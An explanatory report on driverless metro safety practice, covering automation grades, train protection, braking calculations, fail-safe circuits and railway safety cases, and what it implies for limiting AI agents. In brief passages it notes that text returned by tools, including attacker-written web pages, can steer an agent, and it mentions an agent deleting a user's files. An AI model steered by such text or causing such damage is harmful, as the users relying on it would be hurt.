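# Bounding the operating domain of AI agents: what driverless metro safety practice implies

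## What are a driverless metro, an AI agent and an operating domain?

A driverless metro is an urban railway whose trains carry passengers with no staff on board. Each line has approval to run only under stated conditions, which make up its operating domain. A train stops when the system cannot confirm that those conditions hold. An AI agent is a program built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to read and write) that acts through other software, such as a web browser or a command line. Some agents handle one fixed kind of task. Others take almost any instruction, and nobody can list in advance the situations they will meet. Metro engineers have worked for more than forty years on keeping automated trains inside their limits, and their experience may suggest ways to set limits on agents.

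### A driverless line as a passenger meets it

A driverless metro line in Sydney now runs 66 km from Bankstown in the south-west to Tallawong in the north-west, through the city centre and a tunnel under the harbour. The last stretch opened on 30 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026), trains come every four minutes in the peak, every five minutes at other times on weekdays, and every ten minutes in the evenings and at weekends.

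On many driverless lines, a glass screen with doors in it separates the platform from the track. The train stops with its doors opposite those in the screen, and the doors open only after it has checked that its brakes are on and that it is in the right place. They close after a set time, and the train leaves once an electrical circuit confirms that they are shut.

Riding a driverless metro is much like riding any other. For *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁*, a Xinhua report on the spread of driverless lines in China, 毛 and 包 (2026) rode the new Line 8 in Tianjin and found that the train started and stopped smoothly, with little sway even for someone standing. The line has 21 stations on about 23 km of track and a top speed of 80 km/h. Its trains power up, leave the depot, run, stop, and open and close their doors without anyone operating them. In Wuhan, Line 5 trains also drive themselves through an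 automatic washing plant before they shut down for the night.

People still work on a driverless line, mostly out of passengers' sight. RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study drawing on more than thirty interviews across the industry, describes jobs shifting to control centres, maintenance and helping passengers in stations. RATP Dev runs metros, so it has an interest in presenting them well. Its study reports that passengers in many places no longer care much whether there is a driver, but it also quotes an American engineering executive as saying that people in the United States can feel insecure on a train with no visible staff.

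### Grades of automation

Railways classify lines by grade of automation (GoA), a scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body. IEC's *Railway applications* (2023), a draft of its standard for urban train control, defines each grade by how operations staff and the system share responsibility for given basic functions of running a train. The finished third edition, IEC (2025), replaced the 2014 edition. The table shows the split in simplified form.

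| Grade | Name in the standard | Starting, driving and stopping | Watching the track ahead | Doors | Emergencies on the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Non-automated | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Driverless | System | System | Attendant | Attendant |
| GoA4 | Unattended | System | System | System | System, with staff in the control centre |

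London's Victoria line runs at GoA2, with a driver in the cab who closes the doors and watches for trouble. The Docklands Light Railway, also in London, runs at GoA3, with an attendant somewhere on the train. Vancouver's SkyTrain runs at GoA4. *Automated metros*, an explainer from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), also describes a grade 0, for trams driven by sight through street traffic. In the standard, "driverless" is the name for GoA3, but newspapers and operators mostly use it for GoA4. A GoA4 train may carry staff to help passengers, but it does not need them to run safely.

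A metro can reach a higher grade without more sophisticated equipment. Siemens explains that one onboard computer controls speed in place of the driver, and that it works under train protection, the safety-approved equipment that enforces speed and separation limits regardless of what the driving function commands. Much of the rest of the driver's work is less visible, because it consists of noticing problems, such as a person on the track or a bag caught in a door, and waiting.

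The IEC wrote a separate safety standard, IEC 62267, for lines where nobody on board does this. It covers the safety requirements that compensate for the missing driver or attendant, and it applies to trains on an exclusive guideway, which is track shared with no other traffic (IEC, 2009). The hazardous situations it lists include the train hitting an obstacle or a person, the doors injuring someone, a passenger falling between two cars or between the platform and the train, and the train setting off before it is safe to do so. Designers can address some of these by changing the surroundings instead of the train. For example, a screen along the platform edge keeps people off the track there, so the train has less need to recognise them.

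The IEC's 2023 draft leaves the transport authority to decide how safe a line must be, in agreement with the body that has legal jurisdiction. The draft also calls for a risk analysis of each specific application, with its own track layout and train spacing, so approval in one city does not carry over to another.

### How much of the world's metro is driverless

According to the most recent worldwide count, UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), there were 2,279 km of GoA4 metro in 60 urban areas at the end of 2023, or 11% of all metro length. The first automated metro dates from 1981, and in 2000 there were 205 km in 13 urban areas. Growth has been fastest recently, with a 75% increase in length between 2020 and 2023, most of it in Asia.

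That figure is now well out of date, mainly because of China. The newest official count, in the China Association of Metros' (CAMET) half-yearly *2026年上半年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), is 71 fully automatic lines in 25 mainland Chinese cities on 30 June 2026. These lines total 2,073.80 km, of which 1,925.20 km run at GoA4. CAMET counted 830.25 km at that grade in September 2023, so the length has more than doubled in under three years. Driverless running is also becoming the usual choice for new Chinese lines. In CAMET's *2025年中国内地城轨交通线路概况* (2026), fully automatic lines make up 54% of the urban rail length that opened during 2025.

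Adding China's growth since September 2023 to the UITP total gives roughly 3,400 km worldwide. This sum is rough because the two associations count slightly different kinds of line, and Chinese openings in the last months of 2023 are counted twice. It also leaves out later openings outside China, such as the six lines that UITP records as starting in Riyadh in 2025. RATP Dev gives a lower world total of just over 2,300 km, but its map shows 1,000 km in China in 2025, little more than half of what the Chinese association counted at the end of that year.

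### AI agents

There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a system built on a large language model that can call tools, which is a good working definition. A tool may be a programming interface to some service, a command line, or another agent. The agent works in a loop. When the user asks for something, the model decides whether to reply in words or call a tool, and it chooses which tool to call and with what inputs. The result of a tool call is added to the text the model reads before deciding on its next step, so anything a tool returns, including text from a stranger's web page, can influence what the agent does next.

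Hong and colleagues divide agents into two types by the range of tasks they support. A domain-specific agent has a fixed scope and only the tools that scope requires. Their example is an airline's customer-support agent, which can look up a ticket or issue a refund but cannot access the internet or run its own code. A general-purpose agent has broad tools for an open-ended set of tasks. ChatGPT's agent mode and the version of Microsoft Copilot that works inside Windows can observe the screen and operate the keyboard and mouse. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, and OpenClaw, which individuals use as a personal assistant, can edit files, run commands and go online. Hong and colleagues class both as general-purpose, even though many people use Claude Code mainly for programming, because the classification depends on how much an agent's tools can do.

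Companies now use agents at scale to automate business functions such as customer support, healthcare and software development, but many remain wary. A person who runs an assistant on a home computer can choose to accept occasional mistakes, but a company must answer to other people if its agent leaks a patient database or makes an irreversible payment.

For Hong and colleagues, security concerns how a system behaves under attack, and safety concerns the harm it may do through accidents and faults. A rule requiring approval for refunds above $50 can serve both purposes, since either fraud or an honest mistake could lead to a violation. The IEC's train control series does not specifically address security, so the railway practice it covers deals mostly with failures and errors. This gap matters when applying that practice to agents, because they read text written by strangers, who may be attackers.

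### Operating domain

The idea of an operating domain is best known from automated driving. A car that can keep its lane on a dry motorway may fail on a winding road in heavy rain, so its maker needs to state where the feature is meant to work. The engineering society SAE International calls this the operational design domain in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. It defines the term as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function" (quoted in Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, *ODD-diLLMma*). The conditions can include weather, place, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Railways have since adopted the term, and a German specification of 2025 covers operational design domains in rail.

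Writing down an operating domain is harder than the definition suggests. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared the published domains of ten commercial driving systems from three companies. General Motors excludes rain for its Super Cruise system, while comma.ai excludes only heavy rain for its own. Tesla excluded rain for the beta version of Full Self-Driving and heavy rain for several of its other features. A driver or tester can't determine from these descriptions how much rain is too much. Several systems also exclude sharp curves without giving a figure, although engineers could specify the curvature.

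The researchers then checked 1,500 road images by hand against the domain of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, using eleven conditions such as visibility and the absence of intersections. On half the images, three versions of the software chose nearly the same steering angle. On the other half, the versions differed by more than 45 degrees, which the researchers treated as a sign of failure. In comma.ai's own two datasets, 46.4% and 42.4% of the sampled images fell outside the stated domain. These shares do not describe everyday driving, because failures were far more common in the sample than in the full datasets.

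Where the versions agreed, 76% and 89% of comma.ai's images lay inside the domain, compared with 31% and 26% where they disagreed. The boundary therefore tracked where the software worked, but a fair number of apparent failures fell inside it. The domain also included oddities that no one had thought to exclude, such as a picture of a hiking trail that met all eleven conditions.

Four more terms go with the operating domain, and railway and agent engineers can use them in the same sense:

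- a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a train moving with a door open;
- risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be;
- a safe state is a condition that the system can enter and stay in without causing harm, such as a train at a stand;
- a fallback is the planned action that takes the system towards a safe state when it fails or leaves its operating domain, such as braking.

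The agent literature has similar ideas. Hong and colleagues describe a safe system as one that stays within its intended operating envelope and fails only into benign states. An agent that deletes a user's files has failed into a harmful state. The airline agent's envelope is fairly easy to picture because the agent has few tools and someone can write the rules for each.

### Where the two part ways

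A metro is safe because its builders specified the small environment it runs in. They know the track and the trains, and on many lines they have put a screen between the passengers and the rails. People want a general-purpose agent because it can work in surroundings its builders did not specify, such as a website it has never opened, code that somebody else wrote or a request that nobody foresaw. An owner could restrict such an agent as tightly as a metro train, but would probably end up with something close to the airline agent, which is useful but is a different product. The question is whether anyone can state, enforce and approve limits for a general-purpose agent while leaving it worth using, and how much of metro practice still works when the builders do not control the surroundings. Little published work compares the two fields directly, so any answer has to be inferred largely from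 the practice of each.

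## How does a driverless metro stay inside its operating limits?

To keep a driverless metro inside its operating domain, engineers keep people and objects off the track and use train protection systems to limit where each train may go and how fast. These systems rely on a few quantities that equipment can measure, such as position, speed and whether the doors are shut.

### Simplifying the surroundings

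The safeguards in IEC 62267 come from a hazard analysis that an IEC working group carried out for the standard and published in 2011. For each basic function of running a train, the group recorded hazards, their causes and triggers, and possible safeguards. It drew on lines already running in North America, Europe and Asia.

The table matches the main safeguards on the IEC's list to the tasks they take over. It is simplified, since some safeguards serve several tasks.

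| What a driver or attendant does | What can replace it |
|---|---|
| Watches for obstacles on the track | Segregated guideway; barriers along the track and beside bridges; obstacle detectors on the train or beside the track; rules for checking that the track is clear |
| Watches for people on the track | Platform screens, or detectors on open platforms; controlled doors at platform ends; intrusion detectors along the line |
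| Slows down for people working on the track | Work zones |
| Opens and closes the doors | Equipment that holds the train still while passengers board, controls door release and confirms that the doors are shut |
| Looks along the train before leaving | Protection at the gaps between cars and between train and platform; door markings on the platform; surveillance by staff |
| Notices a fault on the train | Automatic status checks and tests; derailment detection; a reaction to unexpected movement |
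| Puts the train into service and takes it out | Operating rules; announcements to passengers |
| Deals with fires and evacuations | Smoke detectors; emergency call and stop devices; cameras and loudspeakers; emergency exits; rescue rules |

None of these safeguards is compulsory. According to the IEC, the risk is often tolerable without one, and in other cases a line can choose between several. For example, a platform may have a full screen, or be open to the track and have detectors. Unlike a screen, a detector helps only if the approaching train still has room to stop.

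Segregation also makes detection easier. The IEC defines the guideway clearance as a fixed space around the track, large enough that a moving train cannot touch anything wholly outside it. On a segregated line, only trains should be in that space, so a detector does not have to identify what has entered or predict what it will do next.

Some items on the list are rules for people, covering building work near the line, foreseeable vandalism, passengers' behaviour, and starting up and shutting down the service.

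Track workers are a harder case, because their job puts them in the space that everyone else must stay out of. *An Assessment of the Business Case for Communications-Based Train Control* (Rumsey, Colangelo and colleagues, 2013) describes how work zones are protected on New York's Canarsie Line, which has drivers. Control-centre staff enter the limits of the zone at a workstation. The system then notifies every equipped train, enforces a lower speed through the zone and disables automatic driving, so the driver must take the train through manually. A driverless line could do this only by sending someone to the train, so it would probably have to close the zone to traffic.

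### From one station to the next

Many new metros use communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions by radio and trackside computers send back how far each train may go. The engineering society IEEE (2025) publishes the current standard for it. Train protection is the core of the system, and automatic driving is optional. Vancouver's driverless SkyTrain opened with this technology in 1986, and both lines that Rumsey and colleagues studied use it.

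A train at a platform with its doors shut still cannot leave until it has a movement authority, which is permission to travel up to a stated point. To set that point, the system needs the position of every train.

Rail Engineer's *Demystifying the safe braking model*, which reports a 2023 lecture by Matthew Shelley to the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, explains how a train works out its position. Tags or other fixed markers on the track give exact reference points, and between them the onboard equipment counts wheel turns. The result always contains some error because wheels spin and slide, the recorded wheel diameter may be slightly wrong, and the train has usually moved by the time its report arrives.

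Engineers allow for this by assuming that the train in front is as far back as it could be and the train behind is as far forward as it could be. On some railways, they also allow for the train in front setting off in the wrong direction.

A train whose equipment has failed might not report, so the Canarsie Line also has track circuits, which detect trains electrically through the rails. Philadelphia's tunnel has them at its entrances. If a circuit there detects a vehicle that cannot report, the next equipped vehicle has to sweep the tunnel before it receives a movement authority.

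The route must also be safe. Equipment called interlocking moves and locks the points, the movable rails where tracks divide, and prevents conflicting routes. On the Canarsie Line, the interlocking is separate from the train control system. No train there can receive authority to enter a section already set for traffic in the opposite direction.

Once the interlocking has locked the route, the system issues a movement authority and keeps recalculating it. The authority lengthens as the train in front moves away. If that train stops, the end of the authority stays where it is, and the distance left to run shrinks as the following train approaches. Staff can also pull back an authority already issued, for example by cancelling a clear signal.

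The system must now turn the point where the train must stop into a speed limit. The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) describes how this works for main-line trains with drivers under ETCS, the European Train Control System. The onboard computer works backwards from the stopping point, using the slope of the track and the braking rate it can rely on, to produce a curve of the highest speed at each place from which the train could still stop in time. Several times a second, the computer works out where it would have to apply the emergency brake at the current speed. If the train passes that point, the computer brakes, whatever the driver is doing.

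Some older systems react only after a train has passed a red signal, and the agency compares them to a parachute that opens too close to the ground.

On a train with a driver, the driver gets several warnings before the emergency brake comes on. The computer may also apply the ordinary service brake first, because frequent emergency braking can damage trains and track. An automatic train is set to drive at a speed below the one at which the protection system intervenes, so the emergency brake never comes on during a normal trip.

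If the emergency brake comes on, the train has to stop completely before anyone can release the brake. On the Canarsie Line, applying it also cuts power to the motors and raises an alarm in the control centre.

At the next station, the driving function brakes the train toward a fixed stopping point. New York's specification required trains to stop within 12 inches (30 cm) of it at least 99.9% of the time. Door safety does not depend on this accuracy, because protection equipment allows the doors to open only on the platform side and only when the whole train is stopped within the platform.

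### Why driving is separate from protection

Driving a train well involves keeping to the timetable, saving energy and braking smoothly. Keeping it away from other trains is a narrower job and easier to define. The IEC's 2025 edition puts the two jobs in separate groups of functions. One, for safe movement, covers the route, the separation of trains, the permitted speed, and authorising and supervising movement. The other, called "drive train", covers choosing a speed profile, following it and stopping in stations.

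The standard Rumsey and colleagues used for their assessment requires every train protection function to be "vital", the railway term for functions that must stay safe even when equipment fails. New York's specification also called for clear separation between vital and non-vital equipment.

Driving software can be ordinary software because the braking calculation assumes that it will fail badly. Rail Engineer describes a "runaway phase" at the start of the calculation, in which the train is accelerating as hard as it can when protection intervenes. The driving software, the motor circuits or a human driver may have caused the acceleration. If the train can still stop in time from that state, how the software went wrong doesn't affect the risk of collision. Nobody has to predict the software's errors or test it in every possible situation, and the people who approve the line can concentrate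 on the smaller protection system.

The protection system needs its own measurements of speed and position, and a connection to the brakes that the driving software cannot block. A guard that checks an AI agent's actions would need similar independence from the model.

The separation only covers dangers that train protection can measure. *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from the European research programme Europe's Rail, identifies hazards that failures in the automatic driving modules could cause and sets safety requirements to control them. Other parts of the project deal with perception and remote driving. Driving software therefore sometimes needs safety requirements of its own. If it does a job that nothing else checks, such as detecting objects on the track, a mistake could hurt someone even when train protection works as designed.

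### How much room a train needs to stop

Suppose that a train is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, when protection intervenes. The brakes take 2 seconds to act and then slow the train at a guaranteed 1.0 m/s². On level track, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay and a is the braking rate. The train covers 44 m during the delay and 247 m while braking, which makes about 291 m. If the guaranteed rate is only 0.8 m/s², the braking part increases to 309 m and the total to about 353 m.

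An error in the assumed brake rate can therefore be dangerous even if all the control equipment works. If engineers allow 291 m for stopping because they assume a rate of 1.0 m/s², and the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s², the train will still be moving at about 36 km/h at the end of that distance. The assumed brake rate is itself a limit of the operating domain. A train that cannot achieve it is outside the domain, even if it is on the right track at a permitted speed.

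Rail Engineer defines the guaranteed rate as the lowest emergency braking rate that the operator can rely on after one credible failure, typically the loss of brakes on one bogie (a set of wheels) of the shortest train. The rate also depends on adhesion, the grip between wheel and rail, which is usually assumed to give a coefficient of friction of about 0.1 to 0.14. Even with every wheel braking, friction cannot slow a train on level track faster than this coefficient multiplied by gravity. A rate of 0.8 m/s² therefore needs a coefficient of about 0.08 and 1.0 m/s² needs just over 0.10, so a small difference in adhesion can determine whether an assumed braking rate is safe.

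Rails usually provide enough grip underground, but sometimes do not in the open. When grip is poor, operators commonly reduce the service brake rate from about 0.8 m/s² to perhaps 0.4 m/s², so that trains begin to slow earlier and are less likely to need the emergency brake. The Canarsie Line can adjust its trains' service braking when the rails are wet.

The European Railway Agency uses separate correction factors for braking on dry and wet rails. On dry rails, engineers can model the spread of braking performance statistically and choose a confidence level. Braking on wet rails is still extremely difficult to model, so the wet-rail factor comes from field tests with reduced adhesion. The very low failure rate required of the onboard computer applies to whether it commands the brakes when it should, not to how well the brakes then work, and the agency warns that the two are often confused.

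The calculation for a real line has more stages than this example. IEEE's *Guide for the Calculation of Braking Distances for Rail Transit Vehicles* (2009, withdrawn in 2013) lists reaction time, runaway acceleration, removal of power, dead time and brake build-up before the train brakes at its guaranteed rate. Brake build-up takes time partly because air pressure has to rise and partly because a sudden jerk could knock over standing passengers.

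The example combines these stages into a single delay at constant speed, which is optimistic. If a fault kept the train accelerating at 1.0 m/s² throughout the 2-second delay, it would reach about 87 km/h and need about 340 m to stop, even with the better brakes.

Engineers repeat the calculation along the whole line, usually every 2 to 10 metres. At 2-metre intervals, a 10 km line has 5,000 points in each direction. If they check speeds from 5 to 80 km/h in steps of 5 at each point, that makes 80,000 calculations per direction. They need to check the lower speeds as well as the highest because a slower train meets the intervention curve further along and may stop closer to the obstacle. They can do this many calculations because they know the slopes, speed limits and train characteristics in advance.

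### What happens when equipment fails

All of this equipment will sometimes break. In a fail-safe design, a fault stops trains instead of letting them continue.

One long-established method makes permission to move depend on an electric current. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 236.786 Principle, closed circuit* defines this for US railway signalling. The circuit normally carries current, and if the current stops, whatever the circuit controls goes to "its most restrictive condition". The eCFR, the online edition of the same regulations, requires all control circuits affecting the safety of train operation to follow this principle. A broken wire then has the same effect as an order to stop. Engineers call such circuits energise-to-run. On a train, current holds the emergency brake off, so a loss of power applies it.

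Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 236.205 Signal control circuits; requirements*, a signal must show its most restrictive indication if a train is in the section ahead, if the points are not properly closed, or if the relay that detects trains has lost its current. The last condition means that missing information about the track has the same effect on the signal as a detected danger.

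Computers need a different approach, because a faulty processor may produce a wrong "go" as easily as a wrong "stop". Suppliers therefore run more than one computer and compare the results. Philadelphia's system uses processors that cross-check each other. Another common arrangement is two-out-of-three voting, in which three computers receive the same inputs and calculate separately, and a command takes effect only if at least two agree. If one computer fails, the other two outvote it and service continues, but the train stops if those two then disagree.

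Two computers would be enough to reveal an error, but any disagreement would stop the train. The third mainly improves reliability. Voting gives little protection if all three computers have the same software bug or receive the same wrong data about the track.

A train brakes if no valid message arrives within a set time, because its last movement authority may no longer be safe. Staff could have withdrawn it, or someone could have entered the track. On the Canarsie Line, a driver can continue under ordinary signals after a radio failure, while the onboard equipment still enforces the track's speed limits. An unattended train has nobody to read signals, so it has to wait for the connection to return or for staff to arrive.

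Frequent unplanned stops would make a line useless, so operators also need equipment that rarely fails. New York specified that no single failure should make the system unavailable. It required total availability of 99.99%, which allows about 53 minutes of outage in a year of continuous running.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is a good fallback for a train. Its brakes can hold it in place without power, and the system continues to treat that piece of track as occupied, so it doesn't authorise any other train to enter. A car that stops in a motorway lane has no comparable protection from the traffic behind it.

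Rail Engineer mentions zones where operators do not want trains to stop, such as crossovers between tracks. The IEC added functions to its 2025 edition for managing non-stopping areas and for shutting a line down progressively.

A fault that safely stops a train can also create a second hazard if the train stands too long. New York's specification classed a train stuck between stations for more than fifteen minutes as a critical hazard, because passengers are then likely to climb down onto the track, near live rails. The contractor had to analyse every way the control system could contribute to such a delay.

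If there is a fire on board, stopping in a tunnel may leave passengers in smoke and far from an exit. It is often safer for the train to continue to the next station, where passengers can get out and firefighters can reach the train. The IEC defines separate functions for reacting to fire or smoke on board and for moving trains after unexpected stops.

Segregation can also make evacuation harder, since the walls and screens that keep people off the track may prevent passengers from leaving it. IEC 62267 therefore includes emergency exits from the guideway. It also includes protection against electrocution for anyone who falls into the gap at a platform. A metro's fallback plan has to cover braking, where the train will stop, and how passengers will get off.

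### What the control centre does

Control centre staff have much of the responsibility for a stopped train. Under IEC 62267, they may handle emergencies on a GoA4 line themselves or share the work with the technical system. Safeguards such as cameras on trains, loudspeakers and emergency call devices let them find out what has happened, talk to passengers and send colleagues to help.

In normal service, they supervise the line and deal with disruption. On the Canarsie Line, control-centre staff can:

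- hold a train at a station, stop it at the next one or make it skip stops;
- order trains to brake immediately;
- impose a temporary speed limit;
- block a section of track or a set of points, so that no train receives authority to enter.

Most of these commands add restrictions. Staff can also request routes, but the interlocking will not set one that conflicts with another. A controller who has overlooked a train therefore cannot normally send a second one into it. One control centre team can supervise many trains because it does not have to prevent collisions from second to second.

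Automatic speed enforcement can be lost when staff have to move a train whose protection equipment has failed. On the Canarsie Line, the driver can use a sealed switch to bypass the onboard equipment and then drive by the signals, at up to full speed. In Philadelphia, the driver breaks a seal, and the system no longer enforces any speed limit. Safety then depends on the driver following the operating rules. On an unattended line, a member of staff first has to reach the train, and IEC 62267 includes manual operation among its safeguards for this reason. In this degraded mode, a single driving mistake can cause an accident if speed is unsupervised.

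## What does a railway safety case prove, and under which conditions?

Before a driverless line opens, its builders must persuade an authority that the equipment and the rules for using it are safe enough. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. In European signalling, EN 50126 sets out how to manage safety throughout a system's life, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and the contents of their safety cases. CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, issues both, and national bodies publish the same text under their own numbers.

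A new edition of EN 50129 came out in May 2026. The British publication, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), lists the main changes from 2018, which concern tests in service before final approval, the tools engineers use for design and checking, and cybersecurity. The new edition refers to a newer software standard, EN 50716. It focuses on the system's life from the specification of requirements onwards, starting one phase earlier than the 2018 text in SIST (2019).

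*STN EN 50129* (2026), published in Slovakia by ÚNMS SR, has a new heading in its contents list for "Basic Integrity" functions, the least demanding class of safety-related function. Otherwise, the clauses on the safety case, its conditions and its assessment are in the same positions as before. National bodies have until 31 May 2029 to withdraw conflicting standards, so the old and new editions will probably both be in use for some time.

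### What goes into the case

The 2024 draft of CENELEC's new edition, *EN 50129:2026* (2026), defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product "complies with the specified safety requirements". This is a narrower claim than that the product is safe. If the people writing the requirements overlooked a hazard, the demonstration can be complete and the product still dangerous.

Suppose a company makes an axle counter and wants to sell it for Copenhagen's M3, a driverless line that runs in a loop under the city. An axle counter detects trains with a sensor at each end of a track section. The sensors count the axles going in and out, and the system treats the section as clear when the two numbers match.

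NEN (2018), the Dutch publication of the 2018 edition, divides a safety case into six parts. The last column of the table shows what the axle counter's case might contain.

| Part | Content | Axle counter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition of system | Exact versions of the equipment and its documents | Sensor model and software version |
| 2. Quality management report | Evidence of controlled development and manufacture | Inspection records showing that each sensor matches the approved design |
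| 3. Safety management report | Evidence that engineers looked for hazards and dealt with them throughout | A hazard log with the entry "occupied section appears clear" |
| 4. Technical safety report | Evidence that the design itself is safe | Analysis of missed wheels, power failures and electrical interference |
| 5. Related safety cases | Other cases on which this one depends, and what happened to their conditions | The case for a processor board from another supplier |
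| 6. Conclusion | The argument that the system is adequately safe if its users keep the conditions | Safe detection of trains, provided that staff follow the reset rule |

The technical report has to cover more than normal operation. In *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, a 2021 guide from the Irish rail regulator, O'Sullivan asks for evidence of how the system reacts to simulated faults and behaves at its environmental limits, and evidence that it degrades safely beyond them. A supplier who states a temperature range must therefore show what the device does above that range.

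A long safety case does not guarantee careful work. *Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) describes signalling projects in which engineers put off checks until the safety case was nearly due, then spent the last weeks chasing test reports and out-of-date references. They did not always do work that nobody had asked to see in the case. Weits and Stanghellini, who worked for an engineering consultancy and a signalling supplier, admit to simplifying and exaggerating to make their point.

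### Who judges the evidence

Under the 2018 text, a system's designer may not verify or validate it. Verification checks that each phase meets its requirements, and validation checks that the finished system suits its intended use in a defined environment. One person may do both verification and validation, but another competent person must then review the results. For the two most demanding classes of equipment, the validator may not report to the project manager, who has a deadline to meet.

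An independent safety assessor works outside the project team and does not report to the project manager. According to NEN, the assessor judges whether the project complied with the standard, whether it carried out its safety process adequately, and whether the system is fit for its purpose. The assessor can interview staff, audit their work, watch tests and inspect equipment, and can add conditions for operating the system.

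An assessor may still be an employee of the supplier or the operator, so the rules protect the assessor's judgement more from the project's deadlines than from the company's commercial interests. This is partly why it matters who accepts the assessor. The 2018 text leaves that decision to the body accountable for running the railway or to the applicable law. EN 50129 does not define how a safety authority should reach its own decision.

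### From one product to one line

EN 50129 distinguishes three levels of safety case because suppliers sell the same equipment to many railways.

A generic product case covers the axle counter wherever a customer might install it. Whoever writes it knows how the sensor works, but not which trains will pass over it or who will repair it.

A generic application case covers a class of uses. For example, a signalling company might design a control system for driverless metros that uses axle counters to find trains whose radios have failed. The case would cover how the parts work together and the rules for laying out track sections, without describing any particular railway.

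A specific application case covers one installation. For the M3, it would include the position of every sensor, the data describing the track, the installed software versions and the rules for the line's staff. O’Sullivan's checklist requires this level of detail, down to positions along the route. The M3 team can refer to the two generic cases instead of repeating their evidence, but must show that the line meets the conditions set in those cases.

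Only the specific application case can support permission to operate. O'Sullivan states this explicitly for projects in Ireland, where an applicant may submit generic cases as support but cannot obtain authorisation with them alone. A railway may therefore use an axle counter's approval as evidence in its own safety case, but that approval does not allow anyone to run trains.

The generic levels save work through cross-acceptance, where one authority accepts a product and others can then accept it without further assessment. According to BSI, cross-acceptance is meant for generic products and generic applications, not for specific applications. Another city could reuse the safety case for the axle counter, and perhaps the one for the control system, but would need its own case for its line.

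The 2018 text allows a system into service for safety qualification tests, which build confidence that it will meet its targets. Because the system's safety is not yet fully assured, the railway needs extra precautions and monitoring during the tests. The supplier and the railway agree how long the tests last, depending on how new and complex the system is. They must complete the tests before the railway relies fully on the system for safety.

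### Turning a limit into a rule

An axle counter can lose count, for example after a power failure. It then shows the section as occupied even if it is empty, which is safe but blocks the line. Someone has to reset the count to zero. If a train is standing in the section during the reset, the system treats the section as empty and may send another train towards it.

The sensors only detect wheels passing over them, so they cannot tell whether the section is empty. The supplier has to hand this part of the problem to somebody else, and does so with an application condition, which is a rule that a safety case imposes on whoever installs, operates or maintains the system. NEN provides a template for writing one. For the reset, it might look like this:

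| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AC-017 |
| Title | Check before reset |
| Origin | Hazard analysis of the reset function |
| Hazard | Occupied section appears clear |
| Receiver | Operator |
| Text | Before resetting a section, confirm by separate means that no vehicle is in it. |
| Verification | Inspect the operating rules and training records; watch a reset during trial running. |

Each application condition must be linked to at least one hazard. If breaking a rule could not cause a hazard or make one much more likely, either the rule is not an application condition or the hazard analysis is incomplete. The wording of each condition must also be clear to a reader without access to the supplier's other documents.

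The designers of the control system can meet the condition themselves, perhaps by making the system treat a section as occupied after a reset until a slow train has passed through it. They would then record the evidence and close the condition. Otherwise they must pass it up to the M3 project, which has the same choice. If nobody meets it with equipment, it becomes an instruction to control-centre staff. Conditions for maintainers, such as a rule to inspect the sensors at set intervals, move up through the levels in the same way.

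Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, observe that conditions the technology cannot handle usually become tasks in a railway's rule book. To indicate how much people handle on a main line, they cite the British train driver's manual, which runs to 948 pages, though much of it has nothing to do with equipment limits. The designers of an unattended metro must assign such tasks to equipment, the control centre or staff who can reach the train.

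A supplier can also use a condition to cover a mistake. Weits and Stanghellini describe a minor error in calculating approach distances, which determine when it is safe to cancel a route in front of a train. The project left the error in place and told signallers to release a route manually only when they knew that no train was approaching, or that any approaching train had stopped. The rule stayed in force for a long time because the project had decided not to update the generic application.

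A safety case fails without its conditions because its calculations assume that people keep them. Suppose that the axle counter's own faults hide a train no more than once in a billion hours, and that staff reset a section once every 1,000 hours. If they skip the check one time in a hundred, and a train is present on one in a hundred of those occasions, resets alone will hide a train at a rate of

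0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is a hundred times the rate caused by the device's own faults. The axle counter still works as its supplier described, but the conclusion that the line is safe no longer follows.

Having more conditions also makes a product less useful. NEN warns against conditions that a better design could have avoided, that users cannot reasonably apply, or that people wrongly believe someone has already implemented. It also notes that more generic systems usually need more conditions, because their makers know less about how customers will use them. This problem would probably be severe for general-purpose agents.

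### How safe is safe enough

Someone must decide how much risk is acceptable before a supplier can show that its product meets the requirement. EN 50126 separates these two jobs in its hourglass model, described in SIST (2018), the Slovenian publication of the standard's second part. The railway starts with a broad analysis of what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. It reduces this to a list of hazards and safety requirements, which forms the narrow neck of the hourglass. The supplier then analyses in detail what could cause those hazards and how to control them. It reports any new hazards and application conditions back to the railway.

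European practice has three ways of accepting a risk:

- Following a code of practice. If a recognised standard already covers a hazard, such as electric shock from trackside equipment, engineers can show that they have followed it.
- Comparing with a reference system. If a similar line already has an acceptable safety record, engineers can show that the new one is at least as safe. They have to account for any differences in design, use and surroundings.
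- Estimating the risk explicitly. Engineers work out how often a hazard could occur and how much harm it would do, then compare the result with a criterion.

A project can use different methods for different hazards. Codes and reference systems depend on experience, so a new kind of system has to rely more on explicit estimates.

An explicit risk estimate still needs a criterion for acceptable risk, and countries have favoured different ones. SIST lists three in an annex. ALARP, used in Britain, requires the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The French principle GAME requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. MEM, of German origin, limits how much a new technical system may add to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

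### Hazard rates and integrity levels

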